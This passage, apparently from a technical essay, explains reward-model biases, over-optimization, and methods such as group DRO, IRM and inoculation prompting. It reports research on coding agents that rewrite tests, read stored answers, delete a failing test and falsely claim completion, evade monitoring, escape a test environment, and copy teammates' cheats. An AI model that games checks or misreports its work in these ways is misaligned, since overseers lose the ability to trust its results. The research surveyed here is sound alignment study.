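Developers use the same method to train chatbots. They usually build the reward model from a language model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. These reward models often give answers higher scores for length, neat formatting and agreement with the user.

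A reward model can learn to favour long answers because the better answers in its data happened to be longer, or because the raters liked long answers. *Beyond Reward Hacking*, by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), mentions datasets in which long answers are overrepresented among the good ones, and raters who unintentionally favour flattery. It treats both as errors that more data would not remove. That is true if the new data are like the old, but the two problems need different fixes.

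Developers can tell the two kinds of failure apart by padding some answers with 200 words that add nothing, then asking raters to compare the padded and original versions. If raters care only about content, the padded version should win no more than half the time. If every 100 extra words instead add 0.5 to an answer's Bradley–Terry reward, the padded version will win 73% of the time.

If padding doesn't make raters more likely to prefer an answer, the fault is confounded data, and adding padded pairs marked as ties would help repair it. If padding does make them more likely to prefer it, the fault is in the specification, unless the developers also want long answers. The reward model would then learn to favour length even from a perfectly balanced dataset, so the developers would need different judgements, perhaps from raters with better instructions.

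The direction of the length bias also depends on the data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* found that several standard reward models gave lower rewards to longer answers on maths problems.

### A real common cause

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe how a rater's expertise acts as a common cause, affecting both the answers the rater sees and the choice between them. People often rate answers to their own questions. Medical experts tend to ask about specialized topics, which produce answers full of jargon, and they also tend to prefer detailed, technical answers. Length isn't a common cause in this sense, because it is a feature of the answer.

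Suppose experts prefer the technical answer in 80% of pairs and other people prefer it in 30%. If experts provide 90% of the ratings for such pairs, the technical answer wins

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75% of the time.

If developers instead assigned the pairs at random to people, half of them experts, the technical answer would win 55% of the time. A chatbot trained on the first set of ratings might give technical answers to people who don't want them.

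Every rater reported their own preferences honestly and correctly, so this is data confounding in the strict causal sense. Developers can fix it by assigning questions to raters at random, or by recording each rater's expertise and giving it to the reward model. With random assignment, a single reward model still averages over people who want different things.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also explain that comparisons can reveal the effect of a feature only if there are no hidden confounders and every relevant combination of features sometimes occurs. If professional questions always received formal answers, no amount of data from those conversations could show whether people wanted the formality.

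### What happens when a language model optimizes the reward

A flawed reward model does little harm if it only ranks a few ordinary answers, but it does more when a language model trains on it. *Better Call Reward* (2026) isolates this training stage with a hand-designed reward for superficial features of legal writing, such as citations and legal jargon. During training, this reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

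In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the same problem with learned rewards. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models on its preferences. As they optimized a language model against one of these, the gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, then fell. This became known as *reward over-optimization*. The survey by Wang and colleagues reports that it also occurs when developers train on preferences without a separate reward model, and when a system simply generates several answers and picks the highest-scoring one.

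Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K from the base policy, the average improvement in true reward is at most

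σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The bound combines two limits. First, a policy that stays within K of the base policy cannot gain more than σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and about 2pM of those are relevant to a particular prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of the relevant answers. The average of the best of n normal draws grows only with the square root of log n.

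For example, if p is 0.1, a thousand comparisons allow an improvement of at most 3.3σ, and a million allow at most 4.9σ. The largest useful value of K rises from 5.3 to 12.2. Moving further than that from the base policy cannot raise the limit and may lead to answers that the reward model overrates.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the rule explained 97–99% of the variation in their results. In the experiments without added noise, every comparison was correct because the gold model defined what counted as good. Over-optimization can therefore result from training a reward model on too little data, even without biased raters. The reward model's errors then become a specification fault for the language model.

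Reward models with similar accuracy can also have very different effects on the language models trained with them. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* compared a standard reward model with InfoRM, which is designed to filter out irrelevant information. On familiar kinds of maths problem, the standard model ranked 67.9% of pairs correctly and InfoRM ranked 66.1%. The language model solved 66.9% of problems before training with either reward model, 67.8% after training with the standard one, and 48.0% after training with InfoRM.

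### Causal graphs for reward models

Several researchers have tried to remove shortcuts by drawing a causal graph of how raters choose. The graph in *Beyond Reward Hacking* has two main paths:

- content → true reward → rater's choice
- length → rater's choice

Flattery, or any other feature that should not count, could take the place of length here. The second path represents biased raters. Length is not a confounder in this graph because length and choice have no common cause, so the fault shown is in the specification.

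Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, do call such features confounders. They study reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. One of these gave 0.973 to a step that required a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5. Their graph has arrows from style to the reasoning and from style to the score:

reasoning ← style → score.

But the "style" in this graph includes step length and common phrases, which are part of the written reasoning. An annotator who rewards those phrases is responding directly to the text. A real common cause would be something outside the text, such as a textbook that taught some students both a distinctive style and sound methods.

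The correction can still be useful. Song and colleagues find internal features of the reward model that are more active on wrong steps with high scores. They then recompute each score with these features set to different values and average the results, weighting each by how common its value is. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of maths problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K.

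*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that features such as length are independent of the prompt. This is unlikely to hold exactly, because a request for an essay calls for a longer answer than a yes-or-no question, so a reward model that ignored length completely would also be wrong. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar similarly point out that the best length differs between summaries and creative writing.

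### Comparing the repairs

The simplest causal repair is *counterfactual augmentation*, which adds altered versions of answers to the training data. According to Lu and colleagues, the RRM method adds examples that break the link between irrelevant features and the label. Another method, CROME, alters the features that should matter.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use altered answers only as a check. They apply simple rules meant to remove formatting, wordiness or stock phrases from the preferred answer while preserving its content. If this greatly changes the reward model's preference, the pair gets less weight in training, down to a tenth of the normal weight. The researchers repeat the check throughout training because checking only at the start gave worse results than not checking.

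On the hardest part of a test called RM-Bench, where superficial cues are unreliable, this raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter reward model from 41.3% to 50.0%, the accuracy expected from guessing. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.8% to 54.4%. The method reweights the data without changing the labels, but the improvement doesn't prove that the labels were sound. If raters chose some answers for their formatting, giving those pairs less weight would also reduce the effect of wrong labels. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may sometimes remove useful content as well.

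Wang, Zhao and colleagues apply an *invariance penalty* to the rewards themselves. They sort answers into groups by length and penalize the reward model when the distribution of rewards differs between groups. Under their graph, a reward model that ignores length must give every group the same distribution, but only because the graph assumes that length and quality are otherwise unrelated. If longer answers are better on average, a correct reward model should give them higher rewards on average, and the penalty would discourage this. A second version applies the penalty separately to the preferred and rejected answers, so average rewards can still differ by length when one length wins more often.

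To test the method, they added "Yes, you are right" mostly to preferred answers. With an ordinary reward model, the trained language model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of test prompts. The first version of the penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the second to 19.8%. But the user suggested the correct answer in every prompt, so the phrase was true. The experiment shows that the penalty can suppress a chosen phrase, but not that it leads a model to correct users who are wrong.

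The penalty also had mixed effects on accuracy. In experiments that linked positive reviews to particular topics, the second version raised average accuracy on Yelp reviews mentioning those topics from 70% to 99%. On film reviews it lowered accuracy from 74% to 58%, even though it reduced the bias.

Both methods require developers to name the features to check or suppress. The *factored representation* in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* is meant to avoid this. The reward model divides its internal summary of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from only one. Training limits how much information that part can carry, and removes from the other part anything that predicts the raters' choices.

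The researchers tested it by adding an agreeable opening phrase to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. They then measured accuracy on pairs where the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the standard reward model and 1.7 points for the factored one. On maths problems without the planted phrase, a language model trained with the standard reward model solved 67.8%, and one trained with the factored reward model solved 74.0%.

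It isn't clear why this should work in general. The opening phrase helped predict the raters' choices during training, so a method that keeps predictive information may well keep the phrase. The limit on information may favour content over stock phrases, but the comparisons don't show which of two equally predictive features caused the raters' choices.

Lu and colleagues instead measure how well another network can reconstruct the prompt from the answer, reasoning that a relevant answer contains more information about the question. Using this measure in training raised accuracy on RewardBench, another test of reward models, from 83.2% to 86.8%. The measure is also an imperfect proxy, because a refusal to answer a harmful question can look irrelevant, so the researchers switch it off when it conflicts too strongly with the rater's judgment.

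Raters can also supply some of the missing information by explaining their choices. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), raters give a reason for each choice, such as that a robot picked up the large box, and training encourages the reward model to base the preference on that reason. This reduced the model's reliance on irrelevant features, but it can't correct a choice if the rater didn't realize they made it because of length.

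### Nonsense that scores higher than good answers

Removing every known shortcut would still leave errors nobody has thought to look for. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to search for meaningless text that reward models score highly. One target ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. In the most successful attack, all 800 nonsense responses scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, with an average of 43.8 compared with 17.5 for GPT-5.

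The reward model gave random nonsense an average score of −3.4 and never scored it above GPT-5's answer. A developer who tested the model only on random nonsense would have missed the problem and concluded that the model was safe.

These strings of unrelated fragments probably resemble nothing the raters saw. The preference data therefore likely placed almost no constraint on the reward model's output for such text, and the search found strings that happened to score high. Length and flattery can earn reward because they accompanied good answers or because raters liked them, but neither explanation is plausible for these strings. A reward model completely unaffected by length and tone could still give such strings high scores.

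Zhang and colleagues removed the usual penalty for moving away from the base policy. Ordinary training keeps that penalty, so it is less likely to produce this kind of text. But the result shows that a reward model that does very well on standard tests can still make large errors.

For the language model that learned to produce nonsense, the repair test points to a specification fault, because nonsense earned high scores on every prompt and new prompts would be unlikely to change that. For the reward model, the natural repair is to train on new comparisons that rank a sensible answer above the nonsense. Zhang and colleagues suggest this but have not tried it. Developers would then have to search for high-scoring nonsense again, because a reward model that rejects these strings may still give high scores to others.

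## Coding agents that learned to cheat and carried it to other tasks

Developers who train a language model to write software usually reward it for programs that pass automated tests. The tests are a proxy for working software, and a model can sometimes pass them by altering the tests or looking up stored answers. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports this kind of cheating in models from several developers. The models received no reward for their scores on METR's tasks, so METR infers that they learned to cheat in training, where cheating did earn reward, and carried the habit over to similar tasks.

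Unlike the Pinball agent, which misbehaved where doing so raised its score, METR's agents sometimes cheated even when cheating could not help them. In one task based on programming contests, they often wrote code to read the answers, wrongly assuming that somebody had supplied them. METR counted this as reward hacking because training may have instilled the behaviour, but admits that it isn't clear whether trying to read answers that don't exist is really cheating.

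### Cheating on a task without seeking reward

"Reward hacking" can describe how a model was trained or how it behaves, and one sense can apply without the other. A chatbot that flatters people because its reward model gave flattery higher scores has exploited a flawed reward, but it hasn't cheated on a task. A model might also cheat even though training never rewarded cheating. For example, if training on fair but difficult tasks taught it never to give up, it might cheat when it met a task it couldn't do.

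METR's inference is plausible because cheating is an effective way to earn reward and METR's tasks probably resemble the ones used in training. But METR did not observe the training. If that inference is right, the cheating began with a specification fault, whereas if the persistence explanation is right, the reward was correct and the cheating is goal misgeneralization.

The model doesn't need to have reward as its goal in either case. A model with that goal would try to work out what its developers were scoring and would behave well whenever good behavior earned reward, whereas a model with a habit of cheating can cheat without working this out.

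Ignorance of the intended goal doesn't explain the cheating either. The boat in CoastRunners had no concept of a race, but when METR asked OpenAI's o3 model ten times whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. (On some other tasks, it consistently indicated that its actions were what the user wanted.) Instructions had little effect. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. METR ran each prompt 20 times, so the difference is three runs and could be chance. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with real research, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts.

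### How often agents cheat

The rate of cheating depends heavily on the task. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on the HCAST tasks and more than 43 times as often on the RE-Bench tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. In RE-Bench, o3 could see the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder.

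Current models differ just as much from each other. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives cheating rates for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

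Faisal explains that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

Each rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so it doesn't distinguish a narrow weakness from a general one. A model would score 4% if it always cheated in one scenario and never in the others, or if it cheated once in every 25 runs of every scenario. The definition is also broad enough to include an agent that deletes a colleague's file, which may be careless instead of trying to fool a scorer. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how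 closely the scenarios resemble training tasks.

Cheating is hard to count in any test. METR looked for it in runs of an earlier model by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. Both methods found the same two cases, but the model found two more that inspecting scores had missed, and inspecting scores found one that the model had missed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, without relying on such judgements. This makes the count reliable for the planted loopholes, though an agent may also find others.

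*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions contained a severe case of the agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% a severe case of it evading monitoring. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that the conversion was complete. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all of them cheating, and that most would not admit it when asked.

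Cheating can also affect systems outside the test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

### Cheating that spreads by example

An agent can also pick up cheating from other agents, with no further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, built from six leading models, that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. The rate was 94% among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

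Vaid then gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The experimenter controlled what the agents saw, so the gap is an effect of that intervention and not of a difference in their training. An AI reviewer's rejection of a cheat gave little protection, since 34% of agents still cheated afterward.

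These results make it harder to infer why a model cheats from how often it cheats. Training must have made the models able to cheat and inclined to copy cheating, but how often they cheat also depends on what they have just seen. A model could therefore look honest when tested alone and still cheat in a team.

### Learning to cheat when honest work fails

Researchers can watch the habit form in small models. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on programming problems and deliberately let them alter the tests. A program earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. No prompt suggested changing the tests.

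At the start of training, both models tried to rewrite the tests, but their own programs usually still failed the new ones. After about ten training steps they switched to trying to solve the problems honestly, but rarely succeeded because the problems were hard. After about 25 steps they went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that any program would pass, and cheating became their main strategy.

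The model of competing rules described earlier suggests why problem difficulty could matter. Suppose early attempts to rewrite the tests succeed 1% of the time, and honest attempts succeed on 3% of hard problems and 40% of easier ones.

| Behaviour | Chance of passing the tests | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Early attempts to rewrite the tests | 1% | 0.53 |
| Honest work on hard problems | 3% | 0.59 |
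| Honest work on easier problems | 40% | 1.70 |
| Reliable rewriting, once discovered | 100% | 3.50 |

On hard problems, honest work has an advantage of only 0.06 over rewriting, so the model keeps trying both for long enough to discover a reliable cheat. On easier problems the advantage is 1.17, and the model may stop rewriting before it discovers one.

Wu and Tang found that one of their models, Phi-4-mini, kept working honestly when they gave it easier problems. The other model, Llama-3.2-3B, solved fewer of them and still returned to cheating. When they limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update, both models returned to cheating sooner.

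Phi-4-mini was honest on easier problems, but the score still gave full reward for rewriting the tests. The easier problems only kept the model from reaching the cases that were scored wrongly, as removing the lagoon from a boat-racing course would. The model's honesty on them therefore does not show that the data was at fault.

### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

*Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that follows from training on a narrow kind of bad example. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may start to express hostility towards humans. Taylor and colleagues showed in 2025 that training on examples of reward hacking can have this effect too. Wu and Tang also cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence that gaming a score can develop into wider misalignment, including deception that survives further training.

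*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect with the insecure code and the reward hacking examples, but not with closely matched examples that lacked the bad behaviour. The researchers also trained one model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and another to express popular ones. Only the model with unpopular tastes became misaligned, although nothing in its training answers was harmful.

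Tan and colleagues suggest that the model detects malicious intent behind the examples and moves away from its usual helpful character. On this account, the failure starts with a correlation in the training text, where characters who cheat or behave strangely are often untrustworthy in other ways.

Suppose that 10% of the characters in that text are untrustworthy, and that they cheat on half of their tasks while the others cheat on 2%. Then

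P(untrustworthy | cheats) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.74.

Now suppose that someone has explicitly asked for the cheat, and that 95% of untrustworthy characters and 90% of the others comply. Then

P(untrustworthy | cheats, asked to) = (0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.90) = 0.10.

Cheating is a collider here because the agent's character and the request both cause it. Once the request explains the cheating, the cheating is almost no evidence about the agent's character.

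During reinforcement learning, the reward makes the model cheat. This is closer to the intervention do(cheat) than to observing a character who chose to cheat, so it ought to be poor evidence of bad character. But training doesn't correct for this difference. It strengthens whatever in the network makes cheating more likely, which would include a general tendency towards bad behaviour. The association between cheating and bad character was accurate in the original text, but it misleads once the reward causes the cheating, just as shorts stopped predicting ice cream once people wore them because somebody had hidden their trousers.

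The survey by Wang and colleagues proposes a different mechanism, in which training on shortcuts teaches the model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. That would explain why a model that games one evaluator goes on to game others. It fits the recorder solos less well, because they didn't involve an evaluator.

Wu and Tang's models may have represented cheating mainly as cutting corners rather than as general malice. The researchers averaged the difference in the network's internal activity across pairs of everyday sentences that differed in whether somebody took an illegitimate shortcut. Attempts that rewrote the tests scored higher on this measure than other attempts, with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for measures of unrelated qualities such as formality. A similar measure of deception tracked the cheating less closely. The models were small, however, and Wu and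 Tang did not test them for emergent misalignment.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

If cheating is less revealing when a prompt explicitly asks for it, developers could try *inoculation prompting*. They add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, leave the training responses unchanged, and remove the request when they use the model.

Tan and colleagues tested a simple version on maths answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 used both on new questions. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

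The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the misalignment with all three sets of examples that caused emergent misalignment. The wording mattered, since for insecure code an instruction that mentioned subtle errors worked, while a similar one that didn't mention them did not.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, used the method to reduce the cheating itself. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming solutions that just returned the answer to the one visible test. With ordinary training prompts, the model learned to do the same. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on that test, the model later wrote more correct solutions and cheated less. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training, even though every training example was a cheat.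 It had presumably still learned to follow instructions and write valid code.

They then tried the method on a shortcut. They selected restaurant reviews so that those mentioning ambience always had a high rating and the others a low one, and trained a model to predict the ratings. Accuracy fell on test reviews with the opposite pattern. Adding an instruction that described the pattern to the training prompts recovered most of the lost accuracy, while instructions that named an irrelevant feature, such as shoe size, did much worse.

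### What it means when a new prompt helps

Every restaurant rating was correct, so the fault in the reviews was confounding. The programming solutions were wrong answers to the original prompts, so training on them involved a specification fault. Inoculation helped with both, so a developer can't use its success to determine which fault caused a failure.

Inoculation prompting also doesn't fit neatly into the half of the repair test that changes the data. Wichers and colleagues describe it as changing the instructions to match the score, instead of changing the score to match the task. A program that works only on the visible test is a bad answer to a request for a general solution, but it follows the inoculation prompt exactly. In the causal test's terms, the new prompt changes V to agree with S. The reviews needed no such correction, because the instruction there gave the model a way to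 treat the pattern as a rule for those prompts only.

Emergent misalignment seems to require both training that reinforces bad examples and a learned association between such examples and bad character. Removing either can prevent it. Tan's matched examples removed the reinforcement, and inoculation counteracted the association. This matches the row of the repair test in which either repair works because neither fault is enough alone.

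In all three of Tan's settings, inoculation reduced the wider harm, but the models still showed the narrow behaviour they had been trained on, perhaps because the instruction targeted malice. A developer who tested such a model only for hostility might miss that it still cheated.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, also left the score unchanged, but restricted what training could alter. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter model briefly on clean maths examples and recorded the main directions in which its parameters changed. They then used reinforcement learning on problems with a loophole, allowing the parameters to change only in those directions. After two passes through the data, the true reward had fallen to zero under ordinary training but was 0.529 in the best restricted version.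 The score still rewarded using the loophole, and some of the less restricted versions began using it after about 200 steps.

### Where inoculation falls short

Small changes of wording can make an inoculation prompt much less effective. In an experiment on flattery, Wichers and colleagues had some success with "Behave as if the above solution is correct", but much less after replacing "Behave" with "Respond". Before training, developers can screen candidate prompts by checking how strongly each one brings out the unwanted behaviour. This check predicted success well for the restaurant reviews (a correlation of 0.90) but only moderately for flattery (0.57), and it failed for a model that didn't follow the instructions.

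Developers also have to know what behaviour to ask for. Preliminary results suggested that the protection weakens with longer training, and two of the six models became more willing to misbehave when prompted to. Tan and colleagues also found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment, although they had never used that prompt in training.

The results do not fully carry over to reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training examples. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Wong and colleagues found only partial protection against reward hacking there. It also cites work by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the benefit to using any fixed prompt in training, regardless of its content. If so, the character-based explanation accounts for only some of the effect, though the poor results with irrelevant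 instructions suggest that it accounts for a good deal.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the leftover triggers by mixing in clean examples, some with neutral or unrelated prompts and others with prompts that ask for the opposite of the bad behaviour. The model then sees good behaviour under many prompts and bad behaviour under only one, which makes it easier to learn to associate the bad behaviour with that prompt alone.

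### Cheating learned from honest solutions

*Recontextualization* adapts the idea to models that generate their own training examples. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* describes the version by Azarbal and colleagues, in which the model answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and then trains on those answers under a prompt that permits it. This trains the model to behave well even when it is allowed to misbehave.

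Switching prompts in the other direction can increase cheating. In "Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels" (2025), Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner had a model solve programming problems under a prompt that encouraged cheating. They removed every solution that cheated, then trained the model on only the honest ones, without the encouraging prompt. The model still cheated more often afterwards.

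The likely reason is that the filter removed solutions that cheated, but the written reasoning in the remaining examples still discussed cheating more than usual. If the developers cared only about the final programs, this is data confounding. Relabelling would not help because every program was already correct, but honest solutions written under a neutral prompt should be safer to train on. If the developers also cared about the reasoning, the filter also had a specification fault, like the reward in the option-A experiment.

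The experiment shows that explanations other than METR's are possible. An agent may have learned to cheat without being rewarded for it, in which case closing every loophole in the training tasks would not have prevented the cheating.

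## Which remedies suit which fault

A correct diagnosis can save a developer from wasted work, such as closing loopholes that did not contribute to the failure. But how much the diagnosis matters depends on what the remedy changes.

| What the remedy changes | Examples | Effect on data confounding | Effect on a specification fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Reweighting groups, adding ties | Repairs it if some cases break the shortcut | None, unless it happens to remove the wrongly scored cases |
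| Score | A better label, a closed loophole | None | Repairs it |
| Strength of optimization | Penalty for leaving a base policy, a shorter search | Unreliable, and can make it worse | Limits the damage |
| What the system learns from being rewarded | Inoculation prompting | Sometimes helps | Sometimes helps |

### Reweighting groups

Ordinary training minimizes average error, so a system can fail on rare cases and still score well. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A classifier that got all 56 wrong would lose 1.2 percentage points of training accuracy.

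Their method, *group DRO* (distributionally robust optimization), sorts the images into groups by label and background, then minimizes the error of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ),

where L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g of a model with parameters θ. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of images. A rule that uses only the background has an average error of 5%, but an error of 100% on the mismatched groups. A rule that uses the bird's shape and is wrong 10% of the time in every group has a worse average and a far better worst case. Ordinary training prefers the first rule and group DRO prefers the second.

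But large networks can memorize the rare images and so satisfy both objectives without learning the right rule. Sagawa and colleagues therefore limited memorization by penalizing large weights or stopping training early. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group for Waterbirds and for CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which hair colour correlates with gender.

| Training | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
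|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Early stopping greatly helped group DRO but badly hurt ordinary training, whose models then did poorly on the rare images. In the earlier calculation with the buggy score, searching a hundred cases instead of ten thousand kept the results good. Weaker optimization can therefore limit the harm from a specification fault but increase the harm from confounded data.

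Group DRO also requires a group label for each training image. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that it is often unclear where these labels would come from, and that the groups become very small when there are several shortcuts. With two classes and five yes-or-no cues, there are 64 groups, averaging 75 Waterbirds images each.

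*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) avoids group labels by slightly altering the inputs to a trained network and measuring how often its predictions flip. Predictions flip more often on images that the network had to memorize individually, which tend to be those that break the shortcut. Rebalancing the data with this signal raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels.

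### Learning rules that hold across environments

A second approach uses data from several *environments*, such as hospitals or countries, and looks for a rule that works equally well in all of them. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues give the example of cows, which might stand on grass in 80% of one country's photographs and 90% of another's. Because the link between cows and grass varies between countries, a classifier should discard it.

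Their method (IRM) learns a summary Φ of the input and a classifier w that uses only this summary. It solves

min over Φ and w of Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), where w must also be the best classifier for Φ in every environment e.

Rₑ is the average error in environment e. Their simplest example has the same structure as the infection, fever and thermometer described earlier. Let X₁ be the severity of the infection, with variance σ². The fever Y is X₁ plus random variation of variance σ², and the thermometer reading X₂ is Y plus random variation of variance 1. The best linear prediction of the fever from both inputs is

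Y ≈ X₁ / (σ² + 1) + X₂ σ² / (σ² + 1).

| Environment | Weight on severity | Weight on reading | Squared error, both inputs | Squared error, severity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ² = 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 10 |
| σ² = 20 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 20 |

Ordinary training uses the reading, because that makes the error much smaller. But if a lamp raises the reading by 5 units, the predicted fever rises by more than 4.5. For a rule that uses severity alone, the best weight is 1 in both environments, so IRM selects that rule despite its larger error. Minimizing the worst error across the two environments would still use the reading because, as Arjovsky and colleagues show, this amounts to minimizing a weighted average of the errors.

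The weights on the reading differ by only 0.04, and they would be equal if both environments had the same σ². Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that when environments do not vary the misleading cue, even unlimited data may not identify the stable rule. A few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

### Whether these methods beat ordinary training

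Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on handwritten digits whose colour predicted the label in training but the opposite label in the test. Test accuracy was 17.1% with ordinary training, 66.9% with IRM, and 73.0% for a model given the digits without colour.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks in all. Carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as any of the alternatives. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) lists later results from the same test suite for six of the datasets. Average accuracy was 70.9% for ordinary training, 70.6% for IRM and 70.1% for group DRO.

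On the other hand, *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) found that ordinary training did worst on datasets built around a known shortcut, and that methods that used group labels did better. The results are compatible. In most of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's datasets, the environment changes the style of the images but is probably only weakly related to the right label, so there may be no strong shortcut to remove. These methods are worth trying when a developer has identified a shortcut and has data where it fails, but there is less reason to use them as a general precaution.

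Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also stress that somebody has to choose each method's settings. Settings chosen using validation data from the training environments tend to keep the shortcut, while choosing them using the test environment defeats the purpose of the test.

### Why neither method can repair a wrong score

Because the care-management algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, group DRO would have had little to correct. If every hospital spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same illnesses, IRM would also keep the pattern, because the pattern would be stable across hospitals. More generally, IRM will keep a bias that all the labellers share. Arjovsky and colleagues explain in a closing dialogue that the relation between input and label is invariant when people in every environment label cases in the same way.

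Reweighting can give wrong labels more influence. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that group DRO, a reweighting method, assumes labels are equally noisy in every group. If one group has many wrong labels, its error stays high, so training concentrates on that group and the model may learn the mistakes.

### Training on ties

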